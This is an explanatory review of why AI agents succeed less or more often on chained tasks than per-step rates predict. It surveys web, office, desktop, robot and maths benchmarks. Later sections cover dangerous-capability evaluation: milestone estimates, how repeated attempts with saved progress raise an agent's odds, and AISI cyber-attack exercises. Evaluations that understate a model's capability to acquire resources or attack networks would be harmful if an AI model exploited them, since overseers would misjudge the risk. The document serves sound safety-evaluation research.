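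τ² also affects how often two runs of the same task both succeed. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, for an average of 35%. If every task had a 35% chance, two runs would both succeed 12% of the time. In the example, they both succeed 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 19% of the time. The difference between the unrounded figures, 0.19 − 0.1225 = 0.0675, equals τ².

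An agent might complete 48% of 20-step jobs when the product rule predicts 36%. The jobs may be a mixture of the easier and harder kinds described earlier, or they may all be equally hard, with the agent sometimes repairing its errors. The completion rate is the same in both cases, but running each job twice can distinguish them. Both runs will succeed 35% of the time if the jobs are a mixture, and 23% of the time if they are equally hard and the agent repairs some errors.

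Like GPT-5, other models often either pass a METR task on every run or fail it on every run. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

Milletarì and Kundu also used repeated runs to compare a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. In banking support, its average pass rate rose from 48% to 62%. But across all scenarios, the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts did not rise significantly, and with 20 attempts the two versions were almost equal. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

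The framework treats each run as a single pass or fail, so it can't show whether the agent tends to fail early or late. Zhao also tries to infer this from repeated runs. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, passing it twice is as likely as passing one task of the same kind that is twice as long. If the failure rate rises during the task, the equivalent task is less than twice as long. For the median model in METR's 228-task suite, it was about 1.6 times as long.

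Taken at face value, Zhao's analysis shows that failure rates rise during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded. The result was clear for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed. The result also depends on the assumption that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. The small model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 72% when the same chain continued to 48. In further tests, Zhao traced most of the difference to the longer lists in the prompt. The assumption also failed for a second model. These aren't agent tasks, but if long agent tasks also begin with more material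 to read, METR's results can't show whether agents get worse as they work or whether long tasks are harder from the start.

### Patterns that point to each departure

To identify a departure from the product rule, evaluators need step tests, repeated runs and checkpoints on the same tasks.

| Pattern in the data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Success is above the product of the average step rates but matches the product for each task | Tasks differ in difficulty |
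| Success is above the product for each task, and the traces contain errors that the agent fixed | Retries or later recovery |
| Success is above the product for each task, with few repairs, and failed steps cluster in a few runs | Errors that tend to occur together |
| Success is above the product for each task, and some runs pass despite unrepaired errors | A grader that doesn't check every step |
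| Success is below the product, and the agent does the same early steps worse in a longer version of the task | Longer inputs or a more demanding start |
| Success is below the product, and later steps improve when the agent restarts from a correct intermediate result | A long context, or problems left by earlier steps |
| Success is almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapses | A limit on memory, context or budget |

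The shape of the decline also helps to identify its cause. If every step is equally likely to succeed and the product rule holds, a graph of the logarithm of the success rate against the number of steps is a straight line. Simple retries make the line less steep but keep it straight. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes it flatten out, and steps that become harder make it bend downwards. A flattening line could also mean that the agent becomes more reliable as it works, so evaluators need the repeated runs to distinguish this from a mixture of tasks.

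Prediction errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. On chains of two subtasks, Wan and colleagues' predicted and observed success rates were both about 84%, only 0.1 percentage points apart. But the predictions were much too high for some settings and much too low for others, so the close match didn't show that the subtasks were independent.

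## Experiments that chain tasks already tested alone

Researchers have built several benchmarks by joining tasks that agents can also attempt alone. Most of these experiments also changed the wording, budget or grading, so if agents succeed less often than the product of their single-task success rates predicts, joining the tasks isn't always the cause.

### Web tasks joined with "and then"

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduces CompWoB, a benchmark of 50 tasks that each combine two to eight tasks from MiniWoB, a set of small simulated web pages. For example, an agent may have to tick some boxes, enter a password and close a pop-up window. The instruction links the original instructions with "and then", and the agent passes only if it completes every part.

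The experiments tested two kinds of agent. Prompted agents use a general model, here GPT-3.5, with instructions and worked examples. Fine-tuned agents use smaller models trained on demonstrations of the single tasks.

| Agents | Single tasks | Joined tasks | Joined tasks, instructions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

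At 94% success per task, the product rule predicts 88% for two tasks and 61% even for eight, so the prompted agents fell far short of it. Some of the drop may be due to less suitable examples. The agents had examples written for each single task, but for joined tasks they had examples of at most one or two of the parts and none of the combination.

The last column of the table shows the effect of wording alone. In the reversed version, the instruction might be to select an item and submit the form "after clicking on the 'yes' button". The agent has to do the same things in the same order, but the fine-tuned agents' success rate fell by another 24 points. The prompted agents lost only 7 points, though their success rate was already lower.

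Switching to GPT-4, a stronger model, raised the best prompted agent's success rate on joined tasks from 28.7% to 56.0%, still well below its 90.6% on single tasks.

The product rule was more useful for ranking the joined tasks than for predicting how often agents would pass them. Furuta and colleagues multiplied the success rates of each task's parts and compared the product with agents' average success on the whole task. The correlation was 0.69, so the difficulty of the parts accounts for about half of the variation in success between tasks. Agents also tended to do worse when the instructions were longer.

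### Office workflows with and without listed steps

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to office work in ServiceNow, a platform for managing company requests, equipment and staff records. Level 1 has 33 atomic tasks from the older WorkArena benchmark, such as filling in a form or sorting a list. The 341 longer workflows mostly combine these tasks. To set up a new employee, for example, an agent has to find the right page, create a user account, open the equipment catalogue, order a laptop and assign it to the employee.

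Each workflow comes in two versions. At Level 2, a chat message lists the steps. At Level 3, the agent gets a ticket with the key details and has to look up the procedure in the company's knowledge base. In one workflow, the agent must delete duplicate expenses. The Level 2 message includes the steps for opening the expense list, filtering it and deleting the duplicates, while the Level 3 message includes only an instruction to complete the task in the ticket.

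GPT-4o passed 42.7% of Level 1 tasks, 3.0% of Level 2 tasks and none at Level 3. After half an hour of training, people passed 93.9% of a smaller sample of tasks at both higher levels.

GPT-4o's drop from 42.7% to 3.0% is close to what the product rule predicts. An agent that passes each task 42.7% of the time would complete 3.3% of four-task workflows and 1.4% of five-task ones. Many Level 2 workflows also need skills that Level 1 doesn't test, such as choosing the best investments within a budget. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o had trouble joining tasks it could do separately.

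Levels 2 and 3 are easier to compare because the workflows are the same. But GPT-4o passed only seven of the 235 Level 2 tasks, so its score had little room to fall at Level 3. A stronger agent would give a much better measure of how much harder a task becomes without listed steps.

These scores are now far out of date. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on examples of web tasks raised its Level 1 score by 18.2 points. That was its largest gain on any benchmark tested, including Level 2.

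*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of the tasks in WorkBench, a different office benchmark, in 2024, and that Claude Fable 5 now completes 97.7%. Some of the improvement may be due to changes in the harness or the benchmark, because GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, completes 61.3% in the newer tests.

### How ChainWorld joins desktop tasks

ChainWorld, the benchmark that joins whole OSWorld tasks, does more to ensure that the joined tasks are still possible. For instance, an agent can't edit a document that an earlier task told it to delete, and a grader may look for a file that a later task has renamed.

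Siu and colleagues started with 361 OSWorld tasks. For every ordered pair, their software estimated whether the second task would still work after the first. It rejected pairs that need different starting states, or in which the first task closes a program the second needs. It gave a lower score to pairs in which one task might overwrite something the other uses, and a higher score to pairs in which the first task produces a file for the second.

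The software then searched for chains of two to four tasks that use one to three applications. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether one person could plausibly want all the tasks in a chain, and rejected 9 of 389 chains. A last check tested each chain as a whole. If a chain failed, the software removed tasks from the end until the rest worked. The final 347 chains include 148 that were shortened this way.

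The chains contain 1,056 task slots but only 189 different tasks, so each task appears about 5.6 times on average. A few tasks on which a particular model does especially well or badly can therefore affect its results on many chains. The published confidence intervals treat the chains as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

### One combined prompt or one task at a time

Agents attempted every chain under two conditions. In the first, they received all the tasks in one prompt. In the second, they received each task only after finishing the previous one, and the desktop stayed as they had left it. Both conditions allowed 75 steps per task, but agents with the combined prompt could divide the total freely among the tasks.

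| Model | Tasks passed, combined prompt | Chains completed, combined prompt | Tasks passed, one at a time | Chains completed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 15% | 63% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 11% | 50% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 23% | 5% | 41% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 3% | 23% | 2% |

Three of the four models completed clearly more chains when they got one task at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed very few either way. The tasks and their order were the same, so the way agents receive a job can greatly affect whether they complete it.

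The two conditions are also graded at different times. The graders check everything at the end with the combined prompt, but check each task as soon as the agent finishes it when tasks are given one at a time. If an agent edits a spreadsheet correctly and then spoils it during the next task, it fails the chain with the combined prompt but can still pass with one task at a time. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to more lenient grading. Checking all the tasks again at the end of the one-at-a-time runs would show how much.

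### The product rule applied to ChainWorld

Siu and colleagues report enough data to compare their results with the product rule, though they don't make the comparison themselves. GPT-5.5 passed 63% of tasks given one at a time. Under the product rule, it should complete 0.63² = 40% of two-task chains, 25% of three-task chains and 16% of four-task chains. ChainWorld has 119, 94 and 134 chains of these lengths, so the overall prediction is 26%. The table gives the same calculation for every model.

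| Model | Predicted, combined prompt | Observed | Predicted, one at a time | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 15% | 26% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the observed rates is clearly below the prediction, and several are above it. A likely reason is that some chains consist of easier tasks, so using one average for all chains makes the prediction too low, as in the earlier example of tasks with 99% and 91% success per step. The higher rates don't mean that the agents recovered from errors, because fixing one task doesn't make up for failing another.

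The close match for GPT-5.5 also hides differences between chain lengths. With the combined prompt, it completed 24% of two-task chains (24% predicted), 4% of three-task chains (12% predicted) and 13% of four-task chains (6% predicted). The dip at three tasks may be due to chance, since each agent attempted each chain only once in each condition, or to which tasks those chains contain.

These predictions use success rates from inside the chains, so they show whether failures cluster but don't measure the composition gap, which requires success rates for the same tasks done alone. If GPT-5.5 passed 80% of these tasks alone, the product rule would predict that it completes 52% of the chains, and the composition gap with one task at a time would be 21 points. The whole gap would come from a lower success rate on each task, 63% in the chains instead of 80% alone.

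The 80% is only an assumption. Siu and colleagues show OpenAI's published OSWorld score for GPT-5.5 next to their own results but warn that it covers a different set of tasks. ChainWorld leaves out 172 of the 361 tasks, and tasks that delete or change important data are somewhat more common among the omitted tasks. To measure the gap, researchers would need to run each of the remaining 189 tasks on its own with the same harness and budget.

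### How the chains failed

A language model classified 320 failed runs, 40 for each model in each condition, by the main reason for failure.

| Main reason for failure | Combined prompt | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| The output was nearly right but had a wrong value or format | 72% | 47% |
| The agent started several tasks but finished none | 7% | 22% |
| The agent kept working on the first task | 8% | 12% |
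| The agent made little or no attempt at later tasks | 1% | 15% |
| The agent wrote scripts or tests instead of the output | 6% | 1% |
| A file or program failed | 4% | 2% |
| Other | 2% | 0% |

The most common type of failure, an output that is nearly right, can also occur in a test of a single task, so it isn't evidence of trouble with chains. The next three types involve more than one task, so a single-task test would miss them. Together they make up 16% of failures with the combined prompt and 49% with one task at a time.

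This share is higher in the condition where most agents did better. It is a share of failed runs, so it may have risen because other types of failure became rarer. An agent that gets the tasks separately also has more chances to stop early, because it can declare each one finished after an action or two.

The shares vary widely between models. With one task at a time, the three types account for 20% of GPT-5.5's failures and 77% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. For GPT-5.5, better accuracy on individual tasks would probably help more than better management of the whole job.

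### Lengthening tasks in small steps

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, which makes tasks longer in stages to find where agents start to fail. A task's length is the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it. For example, buying a pair of wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight. The task's length is still eight if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps clicking the wrong button.

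The minimum still depends on which actions are available, since a robot command that moves an arm to a given position does far more than a mouse click.

HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways:

- Depth extension adds necessary steps to one task. An agent that has to change a file might first have to check its permissions.
- Breadth extension joins separate tasks. One web task asks what customers think of a certain brush, what the latest cancelled order cost and what the latest pending order cost.

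Only breadth extension chains tasks that researchers can also test alone. Depth extension creates a harder version of the same task, and the new steps may need other skills.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. As tasks gained steps, success in all four settings held up or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. It collapsed soonest on websites and also fell steeply for the robot arms. Agents handled more added steps in operating systems and databases.

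The method may partly explain the difference between settings. HORIZON recommends breadth extension for websites and robots, and depth extension for operating systems and databases. An extra permission check may add much less work than a whole extra shopping task, even though both count as one extension.

The robot tasks show the steepest published decline:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second length | Third length | Longest tasks |
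|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

If each task of the second length were just two of the shortest tasks in a row, the product rule would predict success rates of 86% for GPT-5 mini and 93% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both did far worse. In one failed plan, the robot picked up a cube and then tried to pick up another with the same hand, a mistake that can't happen in a test that ends after the first cube.

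But the robot test also gave the models no chance to recover. The model received the positions of three cubes and wrote the whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so if the robot dropped a cube, the model couldn't see this or change its plan. The results are good evidence that these models wrote poor plans for longer jobs, but they don't show how an agent would do if it could see the result of each action.

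Another problem is that GPT-5 mini may have passed some of the starting tasks for websites and operating systems by luck. Wang and colleagues kept only the tasks it passed in a first round of tests. Suppose a model always passes 50 of 100 tasks and has a 60% chance of passing each of the other 50. In one round, it passes the first 50 and about 30 of the others. Its true success rate on these 80 tasks is 85%, even though it passed all of them in that round.

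Chains of three randomly chosen tasks, each with an 85% success rate alone, would succeed 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Anyone who assumed that the tasks always succeed alone would attribute the 39-point drop to chaining them. A fair comparison requires rerunning the short tasks after selecting them.

A language model also sorted 1,995 failed runs into seven categories. Planning errors were the largest category for both models, at 64.9% of failures for GPT-5 mini and 46.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. This category includes both badly ordered plans and single wrong commands, and according to the HORIZON paper, it occurs in short tasks too. The percentages combine runs of all lengths, so they don't show which errors become more common as tasks get longer.

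In one web task, the agent had to report the cost of the latest cancelled order and open the video games category. It found the order and read the total, $365.42, correctly, but decided to visit the video games page before reporting it. It then went back and forth between that page and the orders until it reached the 60-step limit. A separate test of finding the total would have missed this failure.

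### Chained maths problems

*R-HORIZON* (2025), which is unrelated to HORIZON, chains maths problems without changing them. Most of its tests aren't agent tasks, because the model writes one long answer without using tools. But this makes the comparison cleaner, since no website or file can break between problems.

The method replaces a number in each later problem with a value that depends on the previous answer. In one chain, the answer to the first problem is 809. The second problem originally described a four-hour walk, and the new version gives the time in hours as the first answer minus 805. A model that solves the first problem therefore gets the original second problem. The model passes the chain only if every answer is right.

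*R-HORIZON* gives a product-rule prediction for each chain, calculated by multiplying the model's success rates on the individual problems in it. Models fell further short of these predictions as chains got longer. The table shows some of the results, with simpler predictions based on each model's average success rate on single problems.

| Model and problem set | Single problems | Problems in chain | Predicted | Observed |
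|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

The most striking results are in the first two rows, which cover Qwen3-235B-Thinking on AIME, a maths competition. The model did almost equally well on single problems from 2024 and 2025. On chains of five problems, it nearly matched the predicted score for 2024 but fell 38 points short for 2025.

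The links between problems explain only part of the shortfall. Even when the researchers put unrelated problems in one prompt, R1-Qwen-7B did worse than the product rule predicts. It did significantly worse still when each problem depended on the one before.

Models made most of their errors within individual problems. They rarely solved one problem correctly and then miscalculated the value for the next, although this became more common in longer chains. They often stopped before reaching the last problem. They tended to write more about the early problems than the later ones, and on more than half of the problems, they showed no sign of looking back at earlier ones.

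In the chain with the walk, a model solved the first problem correctly but left the walking time out when it restated the second. It then concluded that it didn't have enough information, even though it had the number it needed.

Some models got the last answer right after getting an earlier one wrong, which should have been nearly impossible. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the answers during training. If so, some of the single-problem scores may be too high, and part of the shortfall on chains may occur because memorised answers are harder to recall in a long prompt.

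The researchers also trained R1-Qwen-7B on either single problems or chains. The table gives its average scores on four sets of maths problems. The chains had eight problems for MATH500 and two for the other sets.

| Training | Single problems | Chains predicted | Chains observed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 44% | 20.1% | 24 points |
| Single problems | 74.3% | 55% | 21.3% | 33 points |
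| Chains of two | 76.1% | 56% | 36.5% | 20 points |
| Chains of four | 73.7% | 52% | 43.2% | 9 points |

Training this small model on single problems raised its single-problem score by eight points. By the product rule, the chain score should then have risen by about 11 points, but it rose by only one. Training on chains of four gave a similar single-problem score, but it doubled the chain score and removed much of the shortfall.

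It is less clear whether this holds for agents. *R-HORIZON* includes some web-search tasks, but many of the models had become poor at using tools, so chaining may explain little of their low scores on those tasks.

### What artificial chains leave out

Chains are good for testing whether an agent can do several known tasks in one session. They are less like real work, where the parts serve a common purpose and the agent often has to identify them itself. Most of these experiments list every part in the instructions. *WorkArena++* leaves them out at Level 3, but the agents that Boisvert and colleagues tested were too weak to show how much difference this makes.

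The tasks in a chain may also have little to do with each other. Claude Opus 4.7 rated how natural the ChainWorld chains were on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.4, compared with 4.5 for a set of long desktop tasks written by people. The same model had helped build the chains, so a person might score them differently.

Making chains valid can also remove realistic problems. ChainWorld avoids combinations in which one task is likely to damage another, because a failure might then be the benchmark's fault. But in real work, people overwrite files they need later, and a good agent should avoid doing so. ChainWorld may therefore underestimate how often earlier work interferes with later tasks.

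Chains can also hide an agent's strengths. If finding the October invoice were a separate task in the chain, with its own grader, an agent that took the total from the yearly statement instead would fail. In real work, an agent can also notice that an earlier figure is wrong when a total doesn't match the supplier's statement, but it gets no such clue when the second task is unrelated to the first.

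The chains are also short. If a typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, a chain of four takes about eight. The median workflow in *OSWorld 2.0* takes about 1.6 hours, so a model could complete every chain in ChainWorld and still lose track of a task that long.

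## Predicting success on a whole task from its subtasks

Researchers can check a prediction against results on the whole task only if agents sometimes complete it. Safety evaluators often can't do this, because current models may almost never complete the tasks evaluators worry about most, such as acquiring computers and money without permission. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 can still matter if the harm would be severe or if people run the agent many times. But evaluators would need 10,000 runs on average to see one success, and each run may take hours.

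Evaluators can test the steps of a task separately and calculate the chance of completing them all. In their paper on the biosecurity benchmark *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing tasks that match the steps of a path to harm, so that the combined results give an estimate for the whole path. Their own tasks cover only some of the steps, so a forecast based on them would leave out any chance of failing at the others.

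### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The evaluator splits a task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order, and runs the agent several times at each one. If the agent fails a milestone, the evaluator puts it in the position it would have reached by succeeding, then tests the next milestone. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the conditional success rates at the milestones. This estimate is correct if the prepared positions are like those the agent would reach by itself and every successful run passes all the milestones in order.

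The method needs far fewer runs than testing the whole task. Suppose a task has three milestones and an agent passes each one 10% of the time, so it completes the task once in 1,000 runs. An evaluator who watches 100 full runs has a 90% chance of seeing no success. With 100 runs at each milestone, the evaluator would see about ten successes at each. The estimated success rate would typically be off by about half of the true rate, compared with three times the true rate for the full runs. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, show that splitting a task never makes the estimate noisier, as long as the method's assumptions hold.

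### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues also tested those assumptions on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. The tasks involve programming, logic and arithmetic, and four of them come from GAIA. GPT-4o attempted six and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four. Each task had 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone, and each run at a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone.

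The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, the agent had to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The table shows six of the tasks and the average for all ten.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it and change it again | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
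| Fix a program and use its output | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | 46% | 58% |

The estimates were quite accurate under strict grading, with only one task's success rate falling outside its estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Under outcome grading, seven of the ten tasks had success rates outside their intervals, and the agents did better than predicted on all seven.

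Both gradings use the same full runs, so most of the error came from runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone. This happened in 33 of 100 runs on the folder puzzles and 33 of 100 on the freon problem. Agents sometimes guess an intermediate result, forget to submit it or use another method. In one calculation, for example, the model worked in marathons per hour instead of the intended kilometres per hour.

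The evidence is weaker than "seven out of ten" suggests. On two of the seven tasks, the success rate was less than two percentage points above the interval, a gap that chance could produce in 100 runs. Success was also common on nine of the ten tasks, but the method is meant for tasks where success is rare.

But these tasks suited the method, because the researchers chose ones in which each step needs the result of the previous one. They expect larger errors on open-ended work. When an agent debugs a large program, for example, it can often fix the faults in any order, but a fixed list of milestones would count only one of those orders and so underestimate the agent's chance of success. In a safety test, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make the agent look less capable than it is.

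### Where a helped agent starts

On the hardest task, the estimate was too low even under strict grading. GPT-3.5 passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 runs, and its work in all seven was poor. Every test of the second milestone continued from one of those runs. When the researchers started from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%.

The choice of starting point therefore changed the estimate by a factor of about 40. The full runs can't show which estimate is better. Only one of the 100 passed under strict grading, and an agent with a true success rate of 0.1% would have about a 10% chance of passing at least once in 100 runs.

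A human-written start can make the rest of a task easier or harder than it would be for an unaided agent. In the invoice job, for example, a person would probably save the spreadsheet in an obvious folder, where the agent could easily find it. But a person may also organise the work in a way that the agent finds hard to continue.

Starting from the agent's own successful runs avoids this problem but works badly if there are few of them. Those runs may also be unrepresentative, as with the invoices that were easy to find and also easy to read.

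### Counting an expert's hints

If an agent never passes a milestone, multiplying the success rates gives zero. Phuong and colleagues' fallback is to have an expert steer the agent. The model proposes several possible next actions, a program sorts them by how likely the model was to produce them, and the expert picks the first one that would make progress. The estimate falls with every choice. If the expert picks action number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

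1 / (i × (i + 1))

This is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

The formula lowers an agent's estimated success rate even when the agent needs no help. If the expert accepts the first suggestion at each of ten steps, the estimate is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, although the agent might always succeed unaided. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-3.5 completed the doubling task in 96% of full runs, but the formula estimated 0.4%. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks under outcome grading and had little relation to the true rates.

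Changing the formula wouldn't solve the whole problem. Adding a trivial last step, such as printing "hello world", halves the estimate but barely changes the difficulty. An easy task with enough trivial steps can therefore get the same score as a hard one.

### Repeated attempts and saved progress

The milestone method estimates the chance that a single run succeeds, but someone using an agent to do harm could let it keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance that an agent completes a task within B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. That chance depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

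Suppose a task has k milestones and the agent passes each with probability p. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Such a series could start at about B different points, and each series has a probability of pᵏ, so

P(task) ≈ B × pᵏ

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, its k successes can be anywhere among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ / k! ways to choose k attempts out of B, so

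P(task) ≈ (B × p)ᵏ / k!

Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, so 3! = 6. The formulas are accurate when p is small and there are many attempts, but not so many that success becomes likely. The second formula is accurate only if B × p is also small.

For example, suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of passing each of three milestones and makes 100 attempts. The table also includes a case where the agent can save its progress once, after the second milestone.

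| What a failure erases | Approximate formula | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | B × p³ | 1 in 10 million |
| Progress since the last save | B² × p³ / 2 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Nothing | (B × p)³ / 6 | 1 in 6,000 |

The agent has the same success rate at each milestone in all three cases, but it is more than 1,600 times as likely to complete the task if it keeps its progress after a failure as it is if it loses everything. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of success if failures erase everything, but multiplies it by eight if they erase nothing.

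Many real tasks are probably in between. An agent that writes a faulty program can usually correct the file and continue, but it may have to start again if a failure locks it out of an account.

### What forty failed runs can rule out

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a set of tests with no successes a clean sheet. Phuong and colleagues had published one for a task with four milestones, where two Gemini models each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. From each model's forty failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues estimated its chance of completing the task in one full run at under 1 in 2,700.

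The newer analysis estimates how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. An agent that passed each milestone 8.8% of the time would still fail all forty runs 2.5% of the time, so after forty failures the evaluator can't rule out that success rate at 97.5% confidence.

At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600. If every failure erases all progress, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance stays below 1% for only ten attempts. The same forty failures are therefore fairly reassuring if the agent loses its progress when it fails, but almost useless if it doesn't.

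The difference grows with the number of attempts. An evaluator might want to show that a million attempts at a task with four milestones have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. This takes about 1,200 test runs without a success if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase nothing.

These guarantees also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the tests don't check it. It fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, for example. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, though agents often did so in the ten-task experiment.

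The assumption also fails if successes tend to occur together, as with the earlier agent that passed every step unless it misunderstood the software. If that agent understands the software in 1% of cases, separate tests would show a 1% success rate at each milestone. For two milestones and two attempts, the calculation would give a 0.01% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 1%.

### Predicting results from the size of errors

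Results on some subtasks can be more or less accurate, not just right or wrong. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) predict a model's result on a larger task from the size of its errors on subtasks, then measure how far the model falls short of that prediction.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It doesn't know their heights, but it can measure each block as often as it likes. Each measurement is typically off by about 10%, and averaging four measurements halves the typical error.

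In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues use its errors on this test to predict its result on the tower task. Their simulation adds errors from the test to the blocks' true heights, picks the two blocks that then seem tallest, and records the real height of the tower they make. They ran this simulation 10,000 times for each task and setting. The average is the height the model should reach if it measures as carefully during the tower task as in the separate test.

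They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

For example, if random choices give an average tower of 15 cm, the model's subtask results predict 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm, then its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model can score 1 without solving the task perfectly, because the score compares its result on the whole task with the result predicted from its own subtasks.

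The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. It also included three harder tasks:

- The model divides blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- It also has to build the towers, while random actions sometimes replace its own and irrelevant text sometimes appears.
- It does all this without knowing the blocks' heights.

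Most models fell short of the prediction on at least some tasks, especially the two that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall may be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't, and built towers that were less equal than they could have been.

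The results for building were more mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built towers about as well within the larger task as in a separate test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect when they only had to build a given arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose it. A forecast based only on their building skill would have overestimated their performance on the larger task.

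A longer prompt doesn't seem to be the main reason for the shortfall. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one without clearing the earlier text, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the two-block tower, but they remained well below the prediction.

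These forecasts were too high, whereas the milestone estimates were mostly too low, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model that measures a block badly gets no sign of its mistake and has no other way to learn the height, while the agents in the ten-task experiment could often reach the right answer in another way.

The prediction also assumes that the model can combine the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues found that models nearly always could, but in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The study used only one simple environment and models that are now old. It also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

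### Network exercises and isolated challenges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on both isolated security challenges and simulated attacks on whole networks. One of the network exercises has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

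In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview passed 73% of its attempts at expert-level isolated challenges but completed the 32-step exercise in only 3 of 10 attempts, finishing an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level challenges and completed the 32-step exercise in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Neither model had completed the seven-step exercise at that point.

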